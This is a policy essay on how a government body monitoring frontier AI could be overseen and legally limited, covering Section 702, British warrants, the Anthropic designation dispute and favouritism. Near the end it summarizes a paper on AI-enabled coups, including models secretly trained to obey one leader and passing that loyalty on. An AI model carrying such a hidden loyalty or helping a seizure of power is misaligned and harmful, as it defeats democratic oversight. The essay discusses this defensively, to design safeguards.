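The oversight worked, but slowly. Auditors spotted the pattern around 2016, judges condemned it in 2018, and the most effective fix came in 2021. Oversight offices are also easy to weaken. The FBI's internal audit office, set up in 2020, had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its separate leadership in 2025. The rule on politicians and journalists relies heavily on the deputy director's judgement. That job had usually gone to a career agent, but in March 2025 it went to Dan Bongino, a conservative broadcaster. He declined the inspector general's request for a voluntary interview, and the inspector general did not compel one because Bongino had held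 the post for only a few weeks of the period under review.

### Section 702 after June 2026

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties had been close to a short extension until Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that the choice made it impossible for many Democrats to support renewal.

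Surveillance under Section 702 has continued even though the law has lapsed. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders and government instructions to companies stay in force until they expire. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027 by the Brennan Center's calculation. After that date, officials will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress brings the law back.

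In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to renew FISA Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that it was still unclear on 18 November whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using that bill because members would have little chance to debate the renewal.

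The main disagreement is over whether a judge should approve each search for an American's communications. In 2024 the House rejected this requirement by a single vote. CSIS's *Section 702* argues against it on the ground that the government does not need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. Supporters reply that an agency should not approve its own searches. They add that when the FBI ran hundreds of thousands of searches a year, its lawyers could say that warrants would overwhelm the courts, but that this is harder to argue when the number is 7,413. Most proposals would need even fewer warrants than that, because they would require one only after an agent had found that the American was in contact with a target.

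### Britain's double approval

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5 must persuade a minister that an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. In an emergency the minister can act alone, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the interception must stop, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected.

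The British agencies can also intercept foreign communications in bulk. An analyst needs a further warrant, again from a minister and a judge, to read messages in that collection that belong to someone known to be in the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man. An FBI agent making the equivalent search under Section 702 needs only an FBI lawyer's approval.

Other bodies check the work afterwards. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads the judges and has inspectors who examine agencies' records. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proving it happened. The tribunal can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy material and award compensation, but a person whose complaint fails is not told whether the agencies were watching them.

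Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is the weakest of the three. The prime minister nominates its members and can delay its reports or remove sensitive passages from them. Ministers can also withhold information from the committee. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the report was not published until July 2020, after a general election.

Double approval still depends on honest applications. In 2019 MI5 admitted that it had stored some intercepted material without properly controlling who could copy it or when staff deleted it. Ministers and judges had approved warrants believing that MI5 handled such material lawfully. The judges had no better information than the ministers, so the second approval did not catch the mistake. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law for years and that the Home Office had failed to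 ask enough questions. Inspectors looking at MI5's computers might have caught the problem much earlier.

### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, explains why legislators often seem to neglect oversight. It compares two methods to police patrols and fire alarms. Congress can patrol by checking a sample of an agency's work for problems. It can also rely on alarms, by making it easy for citizens, companies and campaign groups to complain and stepping in when they do.

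They argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer responding to complaints over carrying out inspections. Inspections take a lot of time and mostly find conduct that bothers nobody, whereas a member who fixes a constituent's problem gets credit for it. Complaints also reveal problems that inspecting a small sample would miss. If an environmental agency ignores a polluted river, for example, people who live beside it will probably notice before a committee does.

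This system fails under secrecy because people cannot complain about surveillance they do not know about. The 19,000 campaign donors had no reason to call their representative. Even court rulings against the government can stay secret. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the public knew of the court's March decision only because the *New York Times* reported it. In April, Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, read a secret court opinion and announced that he would vote against renewing Section 702. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he said the opinion raised serious concerns about the FBI, but he could not tell voters what they were.

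Oversight of secret agencies therefore has to rely more on inspection, and there is often too little of it. GAO, Congress's audit office, studied the FBI's assessments, which are preliminary inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime (GAO 2026). The FBI relied on staff to report their own violations, although it accepted that they probably missed some. Justice Department lawyers reviewed a sample of national security assessments at each field office only about once every four years.

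Whistleblowers can partly replace the missing complaints. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 a CIA officer complained this way about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible, but the acting intelligence director followed the Justice Department's advice and did not pass it on in time. The committees got the complaint only because Atkinson told them it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

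### Who would oversee an AI monitoring body

Complaints would work better for some abuses of AI monitoring than for others. If officials delayed a developer's model, the developer would know and could afford good lawyers. It might still keep quiet, as the telegraph companies did for thirty years, because the same officials would review its next model. But if an agency searched users' conversations with a chatbot, the users would probably never find out. Congress could therefore rely partly on companies to report retaliation or favouritism, but it would need inspectors to check the use of people's data.

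Staff would also need a way to report abuse. CAISI's employees have the ordinary civil service protections and can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, whose head Trump dismissed in February 2025. NSA employees have to use the separate process for intelligence agencies. People who work for AI companies have much less federal protection, though a 2025 California law covers some safety staff who report catastrophic risks. An engineer who saw officials misusing a developer's data might not be covered by any of these arrangements. A monitoring law could let government staff, contractors and company employees report such misuse to one inspector general and, if that inspector did not act, to a named committee.

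Congress would have difficulty choosing a committee to oversee the monitoring. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, while CAISI answers to the House science and Senate commerce committees. The House foreign affairs and Senate banking committees cover the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic. A thorough congressional investigation of that decision would have needed at least three sets of members and staff, only some of them cleared to read everything.

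An inquiry into Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows how secrecy can weaken a committee's questioning. In late November 2026 the House Intelligence Committee was due to join two other committees in questioning the company's chief executive about whether advanced chips had reached China illegally. Republican leaders then dropped it from the session. IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) reports that they wanted it to hold a separate hearing on classified matters, partly because members might reveal secrets in the unclassified one. Democrats replied that the committee's chairman had not formally asked for that hearing. The worry about leaks was reasonable, but dropping the committee meant that the members who knew most about the secret evidence could not use it to test the chief executive's answers.

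A select committee on AI could bring these subjects together. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues later reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a select committee as recently as October, although some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats kept as their leader on 1 December, had not taken a position. More than two dozen House members had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly to incidents but, as an informal group, cannot issue subpoenas.

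The incoming leaders have a stake in this question, but they also have good reasons for their position. Existing committees know their agencies and can rewrite the laws that govern them, whereas select committees often cannot send bills to the floor. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House science committee, has named AI as one of her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. A new panel could also become one more body for officials to brief. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged Congress to reduce the number.

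Any committee's members would attract money from the AI industry. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* relays an investigation by The Lever, a news outlet, which found that the five House Democrats whom Jeffries chose to work on AI policy had received unusually large support from AI executives, investors and political groups. The five include Lofgren and Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act. A committee that checks whether officials favour one developer over another should not depend on members whom one of those developers helped to elect. Donations do not prove that members will be lenient with companies, however, and Gottheimer's bill would impose compulsory reviews that many developers oppose.

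Congress could get most of the benefit with a narrower panel. The panel would have subpoena power and staff with security clearances, and its members would come from the committees that already oversee the NSA, CAISI and export controls. Those committees would keep the right to write laws, which might reduce their opposition. The panel would receive every order restricting a model, and the evidence behind it, within a few days. Each year its staff would inspect a random sample of the monitoring body's requests for company data. Members of either party should be able to start an inquiry, because a majority from the president's party may not want to investigate.

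## Legal limits on what may be collected and how it may be used

American law already limits what information officials can demand from a company and whom they can share it with. Most of these rules are older than frontier AI. They protect trade secrets and private conversations better than they protect a developer from officials who want to punish it.

Suppose the Commerce Department asks a developer how much computing power each large training run used in the past year, how the company's models did in tests of whether they could help make biological weapons, and for the messages of every user who asked about viruses in February. Different rules apply to each request.

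### What the Defense Production Act lets officials demand

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the reporting duty President Biden imposed, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can also require a company to keep records, inspect its premises and question its staff under oath. The Commerce Department uses this power on the president's behalf. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a $10,000 fine or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the prison term is the stronger deterrent for its executives.

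Before using the Defense Production Act to collect information, officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. They may collect only what they need to carry out the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. According to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Commerce Department has mostly used this power for one-off surveys of an industry, and last surveyed AI in 1994. Biden's executive order on AI instead required reports indefinitely. LawAI considers the main public arguments against the order's legality weak, but finds its use of the power in peacetime unusual and potentially troubling. Trump revoked the order before a court settled whether it was legal.

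The Act's confidentiality clause makes it a crime for officials to wilfully publish or disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential. However, the president can lift this protection by deciding that secrecy would harm national defence. The clause also does not cover how officials themselves use the information, so it would not clearly stop someone at Commerce from consulting a developer's test results while working on an unrelated dispute with that developer.

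The 2019 renewal of the Act ran only until September 2025. A permanent monitoring system would need a firmer legal basis than a law that can lapse because of an unrelated dispute in Congress.

### Subpoenas and inspections

The Constitution gives companies little protection against government demands for documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers objected when the Federal Trade Commission told them to report how they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court sided with the commission and set a test that agencies can easily meet. The agency must have authority over the subject, its demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency does not need evidence of wrongdoing, and can investigate just to check that a company is following the law.

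Commerce's request for computing records would pass because it specifies a period and a type of record, but a demand for "everything about safety" might fail. A company that objects can usually wait until the agency asks a court to enforce the subpoena, then make its case there.

Inspectors who want to enter a building face a stricter rule. They normally need the owner's consent or a warrant, though a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant because junkyards were closely regulated. Inspections of such businesses without a warrant are allowed only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating them and needs to inspect without warrants to do so. The law must also tell owners what to expect and limit when, where and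 how widely inspectors can search.

AI developers probably do not count as closely regulated yet. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had put only four industries in that category: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and struck down a rule requiring hotel owners to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court said owners must have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker, without being arrested for refusing. If police thought an owner might alter the register, they could guard it until the hearing.

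Congress could adopt the same arrangement for AI. An inspector who wanted a checkpoint from a training run could order the company to preserve it immediately, but could copy it only after a judge had heard any objection. Congress could also try to make frontier AI a closely regulated industry. It would have a better case than Los Angeles had for hotels. The Court thought hotels posed no clear and significant risk to the public, which is harder to say of a model that can break into banks' computer systems.

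### Users' conversations

The request for users' conversations is legally the weakest of the three. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court voted five to four not to extend that rule to a phone company's records of where a customer had been. Police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of these records because the records reveal so much about a person's life.

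A month of conversations with a chatbot could reveal more than a month of location records, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. But *Carpenter* was a narrow ruling, and a government lawyer could argue that someone who types a question into a company's software has voluntarily shared it with the company. Email is probably a better comparison. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to read emails stored with a provider, though its rulings bind federal trial courts in only four states.

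The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars communication companies from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages, except in emergencies or with consent. Congress wrote it with email and similar services in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers conversations with a chatbot. Congress could make that coverage explicit in a monitoring law.

In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case, with details that identified users removed. A safety agency could similarly argue for access to an anonymous sample, for instance to check how often a model's safeguards failed. This would intrude much less on privacy than reading everything that named people had written about viruses, though people sometimes identify themselves by what they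 write.

### Trade secrets in government hands

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it destroys their value. Monsanto had given pesticide data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to use some of it when considering competitors' products. Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. For several years the law had guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. It could not do so for data it submitted after Congress had announced that the agency could use or disclose it.

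An AI agency could face a similar situation if it used one developer's unpublished safety technique to judge a rival. Developers should therefore look closely at the exact wording of any promise. Even with a good promise, *Monsanto* provides compensation after a leak rather than a way to prevent one, and money would be a poor remedy if foreign spies had obtained a model's weights.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. Offenders face a fine or up to a year in prison, and they lose their jobs. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act but can sue under another law to stop an agency from releasing their information. The Act does not clearly cover most contractors, who might do much of a monitoring agency's testing. It also does not stop officials from using a secret without revealing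 it.

Companies have also challenged laws that make them disclose information to the public. xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to say what data they used to train their models, and a trial judge refused to suspend the law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, arguing that the law serves an important interest in transparency. A duty to report confidentially to an agency should be easier to defend, since competitors would not see the report.

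### Limits on use, deletion and expiry

A use limitation bars officials from using information for any purpose other than the one they collected it for. It is the most direct protection against an agency using a developer's safety reports to gain an advantage in contract negotiations.

One of the best-known American limits on how the government may use the information it collects is in tax law. In 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to get tax officials to target his opponents, Congress made tax returns confidential and listed the purposes for which other agencies could see them. A wilful leak can bring up to five years in prison, and taxpayers can sue for damages. The criminal penalty works against individuals, as it did in 2024, when a contractor got five years for leaking the tax records of Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

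The threat of prosecution works less well when the government itself decides to share the data, because prosecutors who work for an administration are unlikely to charge officials for carrying out its policy. In 2025 the IRS gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 people, and a federal judge found that November that it had probably broken the law. An AI law should therefore let developers and users sue, and let a judge order officials to stop sharing the data.

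The exceptions also need to be narrow. Evaluators would need one for emergencies, but an exception for anything "relevant to national security" would let the Department of War argue that it needed a developer's reports for almost any contract. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks shows how Congress can be more specific. It generally bars regulators from acting against a company based solely on its report, though they can act on evidence they find elsewhere.

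Deletion rules reduce the damage from a future leak or change of policy. An agency might keep its conclusions about a biological-weapons test for ten years but delete the model's detailed answers 90 days after the developer fixes the problem. Federal agencies cannot destroy records whenever they like, so Congress would have to put this schedule in the law or the National Archives would have to approve it. The agency should keep access logs for much longer, because an investigator would need to know who opened each file to discover misuse.

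An expiry date makes Congress reconsider a power it might otherwise forget, but it can also remove protections. For example, a 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown. To avoid a similar gap, Congress could let the power to demand new information expire but keep the confidentiality rules in force for all the information officials already hold.

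### What hardware could report

Some technical methods could let officials check a developer's claims without seeing most of its secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could produce trustworthy reports about their own work. For example, a protected meter inside each chip could count the chip's calculations and sign the total with a secret key. Officials could then verify the signatures and add up the totals without seeing the training data or the model's weights.

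Other designs could show where chips are, which are connected, or what data and training techniques a developer used. Outside evaluators might be able to test a model without getting a copy of its weights, which would leave fewer copies to steal.

These methods are not ready to replace inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues, whose paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop, list several unsolved problems. The hardware would have to resist tampering by skilled attackers, possibly including governments, without leaking companies' secrets or slowing their work too much. Building new features into chips also takes a long time, and developers already own huge numbers of chips without them.

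A meter would also provide very little information. The same amount of computing power could train a medical model or a hacking agent, and officials could not tell from the total which one it was. They would still need test results to learn what a model can do, and records or interviews to learn why a company trained it that way.

One proposal, offline licensing, would make chips work only with a valid licence, so a measuring device could also be used to stop a company's work. An agency that controlled the licences could threaten a developer's whole business over a minor disagreement, so the body that takes the measurements should not also control the licences. O'Gara and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

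### What would survive of Commerce's request

| Rule | Computing records | Weapons-test results | Users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Probably covered | Probably covered | Hard to justify |
| *Morton Salt* | Specific enough | Specific enough | Probably too broad |
| Protection of private messages | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably need a warrant |
| Trade-secret law | Confidential | Confidential | Mostly irrelevant |
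| A good use limitation | Not for contract talks | Not for contract talks | Not for unrelated investigations |
| A good deletion rule | Keep totals | Keep conclusions, delete dangerous details | Delete the sample after the check |

Commerce would probably get almost all the computing records. It would probably also get the test results, though the company could ask it to keep them confidential and could insist on secure delivery. Congress would have to add the protections in the last two rows, since existing law does not clearly provide them.

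The third request would be much narrower. Commerce might get statistics on how often users asked dangerous questions and how often the model refused, and perhaps an anonymous sample of conversations. If one user seemed to be making a weapon, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to read that person's conversations, and would not need those of the thousands of students who had asked about flu.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

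Rules on collecting and using information do little to protect a company that officials want to punish. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is the best test so far of the legal protection against retaliation.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

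On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

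Hegseth signed formal decisions on 3 March under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
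| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the broad measures | Ban on Claude in the department's systems and contract work stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment, denied Anthropic a fair process and misused the 2010 law. The officials' only explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who now leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting. In it, he complained that Anthropic had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect. The day after Hegseth signed the decisions, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

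The government has a serious argument that a commander needs to know a tool will work in battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supports the department, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

The appeals court in Washington agreed with the government. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's training had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage". The court also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed an overseas operation. Lin had given little weight to either problem. The refusals she considered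 came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation.

The courts' readings of the two laws are easier to reconcile than their findings on retaliation. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the Washington judges held that training a model to refuse tasks counts, even without bad intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that they did not dispute Lin's view that the older law requires a bad motive. The judges also resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly built safety restrictions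 into its product.

On retaliation, the Washington court decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. The motives are hard to separate, because Anthropic said much the same thing in public as in the negotiations. But if the department had only wanted a more dependable supplier, it could have ended the contract, as Lin said it was free to do, without forbidding every military contractor to do business with Anthropic. Lin's explanation is therefore more convincing for the broad measures than for the narrower ban that the Washington court reviewed.

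The Justice Department did not defend everything Hegseth had announced. It told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former security officials backed the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards, and that developers would avoid adding safeguards that could get them banned. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly important legal question, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing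 Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban remains in force while the request is pending.

Anthropic could prove as much as it did partly because Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media. An official who quietly let a safety review run until its last day would leave much less evidence. A monitoring law could require officials to record their reasons for each delay when they decide on it, and to disclose any contract dispute between the government and the developer. A judge could then compare the recorded reasons with what officials were writing to each other at the time.

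### Pressure over what models say

Officials can also try to change what a model tells its users. The main rule against this comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop working with it, and had told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials can criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but they cannot threaten a company to make it suppress someone's views.

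To tell a threat from ordinary criticism, judges look at the official's words and powers, whether the listener took the remarks as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. If the head of an AI monitoring agency called a developer to complain that its model was unfair to the president, that might be ordinary criticism, but it would look much more like a threat if he added that the company's next safety review was due on Friday.

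The rule is hard to use in court. The rifle association's claim against Vullo failed when it returned to a lower court because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. In another 2024 case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, people who said officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts lost because they could not link particular removals to particular officials. A chatbot's users would face the same difficulty, since they would rarely know why its answers had changed.

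It is also unclear how far a model's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Developers have a better free-speech argument when officials interfere with the instructions their staff write to shape those answers.

Governments have more freedom to set conditions on the models they buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. A government can reasonably choose what its own staff use, but using a safety review to impose those standards on everyone else would be much harder to justify. This is another reason to keep the officials who buy models out of the monitoring agency.

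### Favouritism and early access

The law offers little protection against favouritism. Courts expect agencies to treat similar cases alike, but a company has to know about the other case before it can complain, and a developer whose review takes 30 days may never find out that a rival's took five. Publishing the length of each review would make unequal treatment much easier to spot.

Existing rules cover some uses of early access to models for personal gain. A 2012 law confirms that federal officials may not trade shares on nonpublic information from their work. For example, an NSA employee who saw that an unreleased model could break a popular security product could not legally short the shares of the company that makes the product. Another law makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, but it does not apply to the president or vice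 president.

A much greater danger is that officials could use early access to hold on to power illegally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, which is the need for cooperation from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader trying to seize power would need far fewer human supporters.

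Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could secretly train a widely used model to serve them, and the model might then pass that loyalty on to the systems it helped build. Or a small group could have sole use of models far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

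Monitoring could help prevent the first two, since an independent evaluator might discover a hidden loyalty before the army bought the model. But it could contribute to the third if the government saw every new model first and nobody knew how officials used it. With the models of 2026, a month's advantage might be enough to break into an opposition party's emails before an election. It would not let anyone overthrow a democracy, because those models cannot replace an army. The advantage would matter more if models improved faster.

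The paper recommends sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them alone. It also recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier. Congress could require a developer that gives the NSA early access to a model to give evaluators working for Congress equal access on the same day. More people could then leak or steal the model, so both groups might have to use it on the developer's own secure computers.

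To help prevent abuse, the developer or an independent inspector could also log officials' requests to the model in a form that officials could not alter. A request to search a senator's messages would stand out from normal requests, such as finding flaws in a power company's software. Some legitimate tests would be too secret for the developer to see, so a security-cleared inspector outside the agency would have to check those.

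Favouritism could also affect the choice of "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409. Congress could require officials to publish the criteria for choosing partners, such as running critical infrastructure and having good security, and to publish a list of the partners once the model was public. A hospital that met the criteria could then ask why officials had left it out but given access to a donor to the president.

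### What voluntary access avoids

Many of these protections apply only when the government forces a company to do something. Inspectors do not need a warrant if the owner invites them in, and no judge has to decide whether a voluntary request is relevant or too broad. The confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act covers only information officials obtain under section 705, so it would not protect a model that a developer submitted under the White House's voluntary framework. The Trade Secrets Act would still apply, but a company that wanted compensation under *Monsanto* would have to show that the government had promised confidentiality, and the public cannot check what promises the framework contains.

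The Stored Communications Act may also forbid a company from sharing its users' conversations, even if the company consents. Users may have no idea that their conversations were shared.

Courts may not recognize consent that officials get through threats, but few developers would want to sue their own reviewers to prove they were coerced. Congress could fix most of this by applying the same rules on confidentiality, use and deletion to information however officials obtained it. A model that a company volunteered would then have the same protection as one obtained by subpoena.
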